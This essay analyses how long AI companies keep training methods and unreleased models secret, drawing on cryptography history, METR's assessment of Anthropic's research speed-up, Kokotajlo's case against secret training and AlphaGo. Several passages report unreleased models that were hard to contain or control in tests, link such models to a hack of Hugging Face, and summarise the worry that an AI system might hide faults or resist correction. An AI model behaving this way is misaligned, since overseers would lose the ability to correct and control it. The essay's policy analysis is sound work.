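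Such a secret may also be harder for others to rediscover. A rival with a small budget might try the same idea, see a modest improvement and move on. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some algorithms could even make small models worse and large ones better. Only a company that could afford a large test would then discover their value, so the most important secrets would last the longest.

So the danger of a stock of secrets depends less on how many it contains than on whether any one of them brings a very large gain. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved capability about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training computation, though the models cost more to run. That is about the same gain as all 24 of the hypothetical laboratory's secrets combined.

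### How methods get out

Employees carry much of what a company knows, so a researcher who joins a competitor can bring many secrets at once. The law does not reliably prevent this. A federal judge in California dismissed xAI's trade-secret suit against OpenAI because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI staff, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. Companies keep suing, partly because other intellectual-property protection for AI is thin, as lawyers explain in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*.

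Unpublished methods can also spread by word of mouth. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck writes that staff at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, know many people at the leading companies. Most of these contacts share only what their employers would approve of, but other researchers occasionally volunteer what seem to be important commercial secrets. Some companies follow rumours about their competitors so closely that their employees are a good source of gossip about other companies. But information spreads imperfectly this way. Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew about the training method behind reasoning models.

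Competitors can also work out a method once a product launch has shown that it is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months of its release, with limited public information. However, even a company that learned a competitor's methods on launch day might need three months for a new training run, while the competitor kept improving.

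Distillation, which means asking a stronger model many questions and training another model on the answers, copies what a method achieves without revealing the method. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a committee of the House of Representatives, according to Just Security, an online journal on law and security.

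It is uncertain how much computation distillation saves. Epoch AI guesses that it can cut the amount needed for broadly similar capabilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Smaller distilled models also perform worse. On a test of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek's R1 model scored 71.5%, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Distillation also requires access to the stronger model, so it can't reveal a method that a company has used only in unreleased models.

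In the stock model, distillation leaves the secret in place but reduces its value. Gossip and job moves take the secret out of one company's exclusive stock, but they may not make it public. According to Buck, people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them. An advance like that gives no leading company much of an edge over the others, even though people who read only published papers don't know about it. A method can therefore stay secret from the public for longer than it stays secret from rivals. Buck thinks that few things are now common knowledge among the leading companies but not public.

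### How long secrets last

No survey has measured how long AI companies keep their methods secret, but several pieces of evidence give a rough idea. The best-known recent case is the training method for reasoning models. OpenAI had this method, under the name Q*, by November 2023 at the latest, at least ten months before it released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Epoch AI notes that several other developers followed within months of the release, including DeepSeek in January 2025, so OpenAI's advantage lasted at least fourteen months.

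Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, measured how long models with downloadable weights took to match the closed model that began each new phase of development. For reasoning models, it took 8.5 months. For agents, which carry out long tasks such as software projects, it took 4.8 months to match Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and six months to match OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They conclude that the time roughly halves with each phase, but three phases are weak evidence for a trend.

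These figures measure how fast rivals matched a capability, which is only indirect evidence about methods. A developer might catch up by distilling the leader's model and never learn the secret, or it might know the secret for months before it could afford the training run. Scores on public tests also overstate how far followers have caught up, because followers can train for the tests. Kimi K3, an open model from Moonshot, scored higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 on the set of tests that Cloutier and colleagues used, but they still preferred Fable for their own work. They also measured the lag from a model's release, which leaves out any time the method was secret before that.

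Buck's estimate is much smaller: access to one company's private information is worth, Buck guesses, about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. Company employees whom Buck asked gave similar answers. This is one person's estimate of how useful the information is for AI safety work, and Buck already hears a lot of gossip. It fits with the other evidence if most secrets are minor and a few, like the method behind o1, stay secret much longer.

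If secrets last between six and eighteen months, the hypothetical laboratory has 6 to 18 of them and an advantage of 1.8-fold to 5.6-fold. This is a real lead, but it is small compared with the 5,000-fold growth in computation between the two frontier models in the MIT study. On this evidence, unpublished methods do accumulate, but only until they are worth months of progress rather than many years.

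That level could rise. If AI systems speed up research, companies will make more discoveries a year, and METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that this has begun. Secrets could also last longer. Buck expects a company that is confident of its lead to feel less pressure to release its models, and thinks gossip might stop. If the laboratory went from 12 discoveries a year and nine months of secrecy to 24 discoveries a year and two years of secrecy, its advantage would rise from 2.4-fold to nearly 100-fold, though the stock would take several years to build up. But faster research would also help competitors rediscover things and make old secrets obsolete sooner, so secrets might not last longer if research speeds up.

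### Two secrets in cryptography

Government cryptographers have kept important algorithms secret for far longer than any AI company has existed. Enough is now public about two of these algorithms to show how a stock of unpublished methods shrinks.

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Distributing keys was difficult for armed forces, and in the 1960s James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, began to wonder whether they could avoid it. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalls that everyone considered this impossible, so nobody had a reason to look for a method. Then he came across a wartime report from the Bell telephone company, which proposed that the person receiving a call add noise to the line, so that an eavesdropper couldn't make out the speaker, and then subtract the noise at his own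 end. The receiver and the speaker needed no shared secret because the receiver added the noise himself.

In January 1970 Ellis showed in a classified paper that written messages could work the same way in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. The receiver multiplies two large prime numbers and announces the product, which anyone can use to encrypt a message. Decrypting it requires the two primes, and finding them from the product is extremely hard. Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, devised a way for two people to agree on a key in public. Starting from a known number x, one person picks a secret number a and sends xᵃ, while the other picks b and sends xᵇ. Each raises what arrives to the power of their own secret number, so both end up with xᵃᵇ. (All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large number, which makes it impractical for an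 eavesdropper to work backwards to a or b.)

Academics in the United States then found all of this independently.

| Idea | Secret paper at GCHQ | Public rediscovery |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret key | January 1970 | June 1976 |
| Encryption with the product of two primes | November 1973 | April 1977 |
| Agreeing on a key in public | January 1974, simpler version August 1976 | November 1976 |

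GCHQ admitted its part only in December 1997, but its secrets had lost their value two decades earlier. The agencies recognised this at once. Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, a short history published by the NSA, GCHQ's American counterpart, quotes an internal memo of October 1976 which concluded that non-secret encryption was "a 'SECRET' no longer". Even Ellis, who knew the secret best, had misjudged how close outsiders were to finding it. In July of that year he still thought that the Americans, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, had little idea how to make their scheme practical, and they worked it out about a month later.

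The announcement in 1997 therefore gave nobody a new capability. Banks, software companies and academics had been using and improving public-key methods for years. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, called it "an interesting footnote" and argued that the secret also had little effect because its owners never understood its significance. In his account, a military hierarchy has little need to communicate with strangers, so the British missed the uses that later made the technique important, such as digital signatures. He overstates this when he says they didn't see it as an answer to the problem of managing keys, which was the problem Ellis set out to solve. But GCHQ's discovery did not become a widely used product, and an unused method cannot produce a store of hidden capability.

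The second secret lasted longer. In the early 1970s IBM designed a cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard, the American government's standard for civilian use. By 1974 its designers knew of a powerful way to attack ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the differences spread through the cipher, which can reveal parts of the key. IBM strengthened its design against the attack. The NSA, which also knew of it, wanted it kept quiet because it would work against many other ciphers, and IBM agreed. The Israeli researchers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir discovered the technique independently and published it in 1990. Four years later Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, confirmed that his team had already known about it.

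Coppersmith's disclosure changed little, for much the same reason as GCHQ's. The rediscovery in 1990 had consequences, because several ciphers whose designers had not known about the attack turned out to be weak. The Data Encryption Standard held up well, because its designers knew about the attack and had built in a defence sixteen years before the public learned of it. The best differential attack on the standard needed about 140 trillion chosen blocks of text, which made it impractical.

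Both cases support the idea that rediscovery limits the stock of unpublished methods, but the time it takes can vary widely, from under three years for Williamson's method to sixteen for differential cryptanalysis. Few people outside government studied ciphers in the early 1970s. Today thousands of researchers at rival companies work on the same AI problems, often with similar tools, so rediscovery should usually come sooner. A method that only the largest developer can afford to test might be an exception.

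The quiet way these secrets came out offers little reassurance, though. Ellis explains that cryptographers normally get permission to reveal a secret only once it is clear that further secrecy would bring no benefit. The agencies therefore disclosed these methods because the methods had already become harmless, and the record leaves out any secrets that nobody has rediscovered. AI companies, by contrast, reveal what their methods can do when they release a product that is still ahead of everyone else's.

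## Unreleased models and the gap to the public frontier

An AI company can benefit from a model without releasing it. Its engineers can use the model to write code, run experiments and help train its successor while customers use an older version. The second premise, that outsiders can neither see a company's advances nor infer them from what is public, is most plausible for unreleased models. A secret method leaves evidence in the products a company builds with it, such as scores that look too high for the computation used. Outsiders get no evidence of an unreleased model unless the company publishes something the model did or an insider talks.

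### Why a finished model stays inside

Safety testing is the least controversial reason for delaying a model's release. According to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini test and refine their models internally for months before releasing them. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI held back for six months of safety research, risk assessment and further work.

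Field and colleagues asked 25 people in August and September 2025 what companies would do with a model that could speed up AI research itself. Eleven of them were current or former research scientists at frontier companies. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on factors such as the company's culture or what the government did. "Internal" meant withheld from the public, but not necessarily from governments.

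The most common reason for expecting secrecy, given in 12 interviews, was that rivals could use a released model to speed up their own research. The cost of computation came up in ten interviews, because chips serving customers can't run experiments at the same time. One former employee of a frontier company guessed that $100,000 of computation might do research worth $1 million in salaries. Fear of copying came up in six interviews. A doctoral student expected companies to keep their largest models private and sell smaller ones distilled from them, which cost less to run and give rivals less to copy. The public would then always be using a weaker model than the company's best, even if the company released new models often.

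The need for revenue and investment came up in ten interviews as a reason against secrecy. A startup founder thought people overrate the chance of secrecy, because the companies have to raise another $20 billion every year and investors want to see growth. The possibility that governments would step in came up in seven interviews.

These are the guesses of a small group. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, including some they found through papers on self-improving AI, so those who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject. The count also depends on the wording. By a looser measure in the same paper, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding and research models for themselves.

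### What unreleased models have done

In August 2025, AI Frontiers reported that OpenAI had a model able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and would not release it for months. OpenAI launched GPT-5 the same month, but the unreleased model was better at mathematics.

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities*, published a year later on 10 August 2026, reports that a staff member asked an unreleased research version of Claude to attempt a far harder problem, the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture concerns a function whose zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed, and holds that all the zeros, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. The model didn't prove the hypothesis, but it raised the proven minimum share of these zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic did not expect the same techniques to lead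 to a full proof.

On 20 November, 102 days later, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had settled the Riemann hypothesis, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved math's greatest riddle* (2026) calls the biggest open question in pure mathematics. The proof takes up more than 250,000 pages, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. Alpöge also published millions of lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. In the Axios report *AI employees sound alarm*, Mills (2026) reports that the model was again an unreleased research version of Claude, and that an unreleased OpenAI model had helped with hundreds of other proofs.

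Readers of the August announcement knew that Anthropic had a model capable of original work on this problem, but they would have had little reason to expect the proof by November.

### Two refutations in one month

A result from October gives some idea of what the nearest rival knows when the public is surprised. It concerned the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is about a logic problem called 3-SAT. Given a list of conditions, each on three variables that can be true or false, the task is to find out whether any choice of values meets all the conditions. With n variables there are 2ⁿ possible choices. Some methods are faster than trying them all, but the hypothesis was that even the best one needs a time that grows exponentially with n.

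On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a refutation found by its AI, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*. Anthropic published its own refutation that month in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. An internal Claude model had found the central algorithm on 16 October without human input.

Claude had its algorithm ten days before OpenAI's release, so it can't have copied the published answer. The news overturned a basic assumption for computer scientists, who had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems were hard, but Anthropic's staff already had their own refutation. A result that surprises the public may therefore not surprise the developer's nearest rival. However, this is only one result, and two companies can be level in theoretical computer science and far apart in other fields. It also doesn't show that either company knew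 beforehand what the other had found.

### How long the known gaps are

Companies seldom say when they first had a model, so public dates put only rough limits on the gaps.

| Result | Model inside the company | Public learned of the result | Release of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal level at the mathematics olympiad (OpenAI) | By August 2025 | By August 2025 | Still months away on 28 August 2025 |
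| Better bound for the zeros in the Riemann hypothesis (Anthropic) | Before 10 August 2026 | 10 August 2026 | Not by 10 August 2026 |
| Algorithm for 3-SAT (Anthropic) | By 16 October 2026 | By the end of October 2026 | Still internal when it found the algorithm |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis (Anthropic) | Before 20 November 2026 | 20 November 2026 | Not by 24 November 2026 |

The six months before GPT-4 and the "months" for the olympiad model both fit Kokotajlo's guess of three to nine months before the public hears of a new capability. But both figures measure the time until release, and the news can come earlier. The public heard about the olympiad result long before it could use the model, and the same seems to be true of the Riemann proof.

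That counts against the second premise in its strict form, since outsiders did know that stronger models existed. But the companies chose what to announce. Announcing a famous proof makes a company look good and endangers nobody, but the company has good reasons to keep quiet about a model's skill at breaking into computers or training other models. Outsiders also can't tell from a proof how many attempts failed, or how much computation the successful one took.

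### What insiders told Axios

For the Axios report, published on 24 November, Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed anyone could release these models safely. The models had reportedly been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep all future frontier models for internal use.

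Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic disputed the gap in their replies. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." In this view, the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of a model as well as any release. The spokesperson said that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the pre-training of a recent model to allow for more security.

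The sources were anonymous, and worried employees are probably more likely than contented ones to talk to a journalist. "Far more powerful" is also imprecise. But the autumn's results support their claim, at least in mathematics.

Mills says unreleased models caused some of the industry's worst incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. So the public may first feel the effects of a new capability through an accident before the model is released. The effects could also reach the public through finished work. Some people think companies should keep their strongest models internal and use them to offer outsiders products for business, science or mathematics. Outsiders would then see a proof or a drug candidate, but not the model that produced it.

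### How internal models widen the gap

When internal models speed up a company's research, the gap to the public frontier widens even if the release delay stays the same. By the lag formula given earlier, doubling the pace of progress squares the gap. With time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, Kokotajlo's delay of three to nine months means a gap of 1.8 to 5.7 times. At twice that pace, the same delay would mean a gap of 3.2 to 32 times.

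The delay may also grow as models become more valuable for research, and an AI Frontiers essay predicted that some important systems might never be released. Its example was a coding assistant that Google trained on its own private data and kept for its engineers.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), published by the research group Forethought, examines whether the loop would keep accelerating if AI systems did all the research while the stock of chips stayed fixed. The outcome depends on *r*, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Progress keeps accelerating if *r* is greater than 1.

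This is because each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, which halves the time any given amount of research takes. But the easier ideas are found first, so each doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, and therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long. If *r* is 2 and one doubling takes six months, the next two take about 4.2 and 3 months. If *r* is 0.5, they take 12 and 24 months, and progress slows.

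Two main bottlenecks could stop the loop even if *r* is above 1. Researchers need computation to test their ideas, and many AI researchers would have to share the same chips. New models also take time to train, so even a method discovered quickly doesn't produce a more capable model until a training run has finished, which may take months.

The bottleneck in experiments also means that AI must help researchers a great deal before a company's progress speeds up even modestly. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more productive researchers' labour must become for overall progress to double. Suppose growing computation and better methods used to contribute equally, one unit each a year. Without faster growth in computation, methods must contribute three units to bring the total to four, so they have to improve three times as fast. Cotra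 allows for a range of two to three times. If labour and the computation for experiments matter equally in finding methods, progress in methods grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to become four to nine times as productive. Because each new idea is also harder to find than the last, Cotra estimates roughly tenfold, with a lot of uncertainty.

A tenfold speed-up in this sense means much more than having ten times as many employees. It is as if each researcher had ten working days for every day that passed outside. The calculation depends heavily on the assumption of equal importance. Keeping up the new pace would also require ever more help from AI, which is a reason to doubt that it will last. Cotra nevertheless thinks that the loop could compound very quickly, and that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

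### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Cotra was responding to METR's assessment of Anthropic, which is the most detailed outside evidence on whether such a loop has begun. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about 15 staff and reviewed internal data on test scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

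The evaluators relied on records and interviews. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that they had no chance to try the unreleased models and did not ask for one. They dated models that Anthropic never released by when most employees gained access, which let them place these models on the same timeline as the public ones.

Their main published measure is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about task difficulty, which mostly fitted the data about as well, gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The 1.9 estimate fell to 1.4 when the evaluators included models from all developers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding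 Up the Teams Building AI*, also points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to messier work.

Most of the team endorsed the overall estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up. They were confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. They subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. One researcher told them that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. According to Bot Mutiny, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though staff saw early signs that it might soon.

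In informal emoji polls on the company's chat system, Anthropic's staff also estimated that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times as fast at their own work. That is close to Cotra's tenfold figure, but METR treated it as very loose evidence, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. Not long before, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had called even a fourfold speed-up very unlikely.

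Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted evidence including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could state its highest-level conclusions and say where they depended on hidden evidence, but some of the redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they hid. Anthropic withheld the information on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, agreed with many of the conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to verify.

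Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computation between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. METR observed that criticising redactions could lead companies to deny it access in future. This gives METR a reason to soften its criticism, which matters to readers who have to trust its judgement.

The most telling comparison for the second premise is between Anthropic's public risk report from August and the confidential version it gave METR. In the public report, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the confidential version, its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the confidential version.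 It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress due to AI, whether the company observes it or expects it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. In an amended filing of 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Outsiders thus learned of a possible July crossing nearly four months later.

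Mowshowitz argues that someone who looked only at public models could have seen a steady rate of progress with a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes that Anthropic credited that jump to human research without giving details. The steady rate disappears once the unreleased models are added to the chart.

Some careful observers underestimated how much AI would speed up progress. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, whose forecasts for 2025 appear above, had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. But Mowshowitz was not surprised, and points out that the document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more six weeks earlier. People inside the companies had also been saying publicly that progress was very fast. Outsiders could have inferred the direction of the change from this, but not its size or causes.

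### Kokotajlo's case against training in secret

Kokotajlo's essay for the AI Futures Project considers what happens when this loop produces AGI. He expects the company's leaders to keep the system secret for months while it automates their research. He thinks even leaders with bad motives would bring in the White House, because the government might shut the project down if an employee exposed it to a president who had been left out. A president who already knew would see that employee as a traitor. Officials would then avoid consulting many outside experts, because each one might leak.

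So a few dozen people would have to decide whether the system was safe. Kokotajlo compares them to the Manhattan Project physicists who worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere and did calculations until they were satisfied that it wouldn't. He expects similar arguments about AGI, with fewer calculations and more speculation. Some faults in an AI system would be manageable because people would notice and correct them. Others would lead the system to hide the fault or resist correction, and if the system is more capable than its makers, one such fault could be catastrophic. Kokotajlo thinks a secret project would most likely produce a system that has this kind of fault but that the people in charge believe is trustworthy.

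He also worries about projects that succeed. Leaders who had made reckless decisions might fear being put on trial if they gave up power, and might ask their AI systems how to avoid it. He used to think it was enough for good people to get there first, but now thinks even they would be tempted.

He proposes that public reporting and outside access begin when a company's models reach some agreed score. At least ten thousand researchers would be able to use the models, and employees could publicly criticise the company's safety arguments without prior approval. He estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the systems, but he is less sure of these proposals than of the danger.

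Leaks may prevent such secrecy from lasting. Researchers in the interview study mentioned leaks and a culture of boasting, and the Axios report relied on more than two dozen people who were willing to talk. But they revealed only that stronger models existed and that staff were afraid of them, which is not enough for an outside scientist to test a safety argument. Leaks also come late, and Kokotajlo's scenario requires only a few months.

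Another objection to openness is that ten thousand outsiders with access would include some who wanted to copy the model, and serving them would take chips that the company needs for other things. AI Frontiers focuses mostly on the risk of theft and sabotage, and proposes that companies tell the government more about their internal systems and guard them better. It also suggests that the delay before release could serve as an "adaptation buffer", in which security firms use the new models to find and repair software flaws before attackers have anything comparable. The company would have to give those firms access to the models before release.

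Kokotajlo concedes that bad actors would learn some things sooner, but thinks people exaggerate this harm, because China's government will probably find out through spying anyway. The two refutations in October partly support his view, since a close rival had reached the same result independently. The redactions at Anthropic are harder for him to dismiss, because they protected details of how the company makes progress, which a rival with equally good models might still not know. He doesn't ask companies to publish recipes, but METR found much of its best evidence about the pace of research in details like these.

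Anthropic favours a narrower solution. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic has begun to give a METR team access like an employee's, so that the evaluators can understand its systems nearly as well as it does and report their conclusions. This partly answers Kokotajlo's complaint, since people with no stake in the company would read the evidence. However, he wants thousands of readers and this adds only a handful, and the company still decides how much of the evidence they may share.

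## AlphaGo in 2016: what was hidden and what surprised people

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one. It is probably the best-known surprise in AI. Secrecy caused part of the surprise, because DeepMind had kept an earlier victory secret for months and had gone on improving the program out of public view. But outsiders also overlooked research that DeepMind had published, and few expected anyone to use so much computing power on a board game. The case is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem that secrecy makes progress jump.

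In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. A player has about 250 legal moves at each turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, so no computer can check every sequence. Players measure their strength in dan, with separate scales for amateurs and professionals. The weaker player starts with extra stones on the board, roughly one for each amateur dan of difference.

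### The matches and when the public heard of them

Fan Hui, a professional 2 dan and three-time European champion, played AlphaGo in London from 5 to 9 October 2015. AlphaGo won all five formal games, while Fan won two of five informal games played at a faster pace. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) notes that no program had previously beaten a professional in a full-sized game without handicap stones.

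The public learned of the match on 27 January 2016, 110 days after the last game, when DeepMind's paper came out in *Nature*. The journal had received the manuscript on 11 November and accepted it on 5 January, so review and publication took 77 of the 110 days. DeepMind could have announced the result sooner, but a delay like this is normal for a scientific paper. Kokotajlo guesses that the delay for new capabilities today is three to nine months, which puts this one at the short end.

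The match against Lee took place in Seoul from 9 to 15 March, and over 200 million people watched it, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*.

DeepMind tested its next version of AlphaGo anonymously. On 29 December 2016 an unknown player called Magister, soon renamed Master, began beating professionals on a Go website. It played about ten games a day with hardly any rest, which made many people suspect a machine. Scientific American's *Secret Test of Google AI Bot Stops Top Go Players* reported that by 4 January it had won 60 games and lost none, and had beaten Ke Jie, then the world number one. That day DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis confirmed that Master was a new prototype of AlphaGo. According to American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo confirmed as Master/Magister* (2017), he said the company had wanted "to check that it's working as well as we hoped". Ke Jie had known beforehand, but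 the other players had not.

| Event | When it happened | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Win over Fan Hui, 5–0 | 5–9 October 2015 | 27 January 2016 |
| Win over Lee Sedol, 4–1 | 9–15 March 2016 | As it happened |
| Master's 60 online wins | 29 December 2016 to 4 January 2017 | Results at once, the player's identity on 4 January |

### Who thought it was ten years away

Google DeepMind says AlphaGo's victory came a decade before experts thought possible. At least two well-known forecasts from 2014 fit that description. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, told *Wired* that a machine might win without a handicap in "maybe ten years", but added that he didn't like making predictions. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that Go programs had been improving by about one dan a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade if they kept to that rate.

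Specialists also expected progress to come from the wrong source. *Go-bot, go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) reported that in July 2014 the best programs played like very strong amateurs. They relied on Monte Carlo tree search, in which the computer plays out huge numbers of partly random games from the current position and favors the moves that most often lead to a win. The method had brought rapid gains from about 2005, but progress had since slowed. The researchers expected programs to match the grand masters eventually, through better search with "a dash of knowledge" added, and did not mention neural networks.

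Still, there is little evidence that experts in general expected another decade. Silver and colleagues wrote in their paper that people had believed the feat to be "at least a decade away", and cited three works. One was the *Wired* article with Coulom's guess. The other two date from 2000 and 2002, when a forecast of at least a decade would have been correct.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who reviewed the evidence soon after the Fan match became public, found several people who had expected a win much sooner. In 2015 he had asked Michael Bowling, whose group had essentially solved a form of poker, how long superhuman Go would take, and Bowling said five years at most. In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the trend and predicted that programs would overtake the best humans in four years, one year too early. Brundage knew of no rigorous survey of expert opinion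 on computer Go, and without one nobody can say how surprised the field as a whole should have been.

### What DeepMind had already published

AlphaGo added two neural networks to the tree search that earlier programs used. A policy network proposed moves that a strong player might make, so the search wasted less time on bad ones. A value network estimated who would win from a given position. AlphaGo evaluated a position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one quick simulated game.

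The policy network was not secret. In December 2014, ten months before the Fan match, *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) described a network that correctly predicted an expert's next move 55% of the time. The policy network in the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan had almost the same accuracy, 55.4%. The 2014 network chose its moves without looking ahead, yet it played as well as a strong search program that examined two million positions per move. Two of the paper's four authors worked at DeepMind.

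The same month, *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2014) also reported that a network from the University of Edinburgh predicted 44% of expert moves and won some games against a leading search program. So by the end of 2014, anyone who followed the research could have read that neural networks had learned a good deal about Go by imitation, and that a company with Google's resources was working on it. Combining such a network with search was a fairly obvious next step.

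The value network was the main thing outsiders didn't know about. DeepMind found that it couldn't train one properly on human games, because the network memorised how particular games had ended and did badly on new ones. It solved this by having the program play 30 million games against itself and training the network on a single position from each. This is a good example of the unpublished know-how discussed in earlier sections. The method is easy to explain, but a rival starting from the 2014 papers would have had to work it out.

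Silver and colleagues also measured how much each part contributed. They rated the programs on the Elo scale, where a player rated *d* points higher than an opponent wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). A 230-point lead means winning about 79% of games and corresponds to roughly one amateur dan. Crazy Stone was rated 1,929. AlphaGo on a single machine was rated 2,416 with the value network switched off and 2,890 with it on.

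The version without a value network was therefore already 487 points ahead of Crazy Stone, or about two dan, and the value network added another 474. Roughly half of AlphaGo's lead on a single machine came from ideas that were already public, along with DeepMind's engineering and hardware. Publishing the value network early would have let outsiders anticipate the other half, if they had paid more attention to it than they did to the 2014 papers.

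### How much of the jump was hardware

The version that played Fan ran across many machines, with 1,202 ordinary processors (CPUs) and 176 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run neural networks fastest. Crazy Stone used 32 CPUs in DeepMind's tests. Small teams with modest hardware and data had produced the old trend, so Brundage thought forecasters should have expected something better once a large company made a serious effort. He thought AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of schedule on reported performance alone, but it was not obvious to him whether it was ahead of a trend that allowed for the extra hardware, data and effort.

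The ratings in the *Nature* paper give some idea of how much the hardware mattered.

| Program | CPUs | GPUs | Elo rating | Lead over Crazy Stone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 32 | 0 | 1,929 | – |
| AlphaGo, one GPU | 48 | 1 | 2,181 | 252 |
| AlphaGo, two GPUs | 48 | 2 | 2,738 | 809 |
| AlphaGo, full single machine | 48 | 8 | 2,890 | 961 |
| AlphaGo, many machines | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 | 1,211 |

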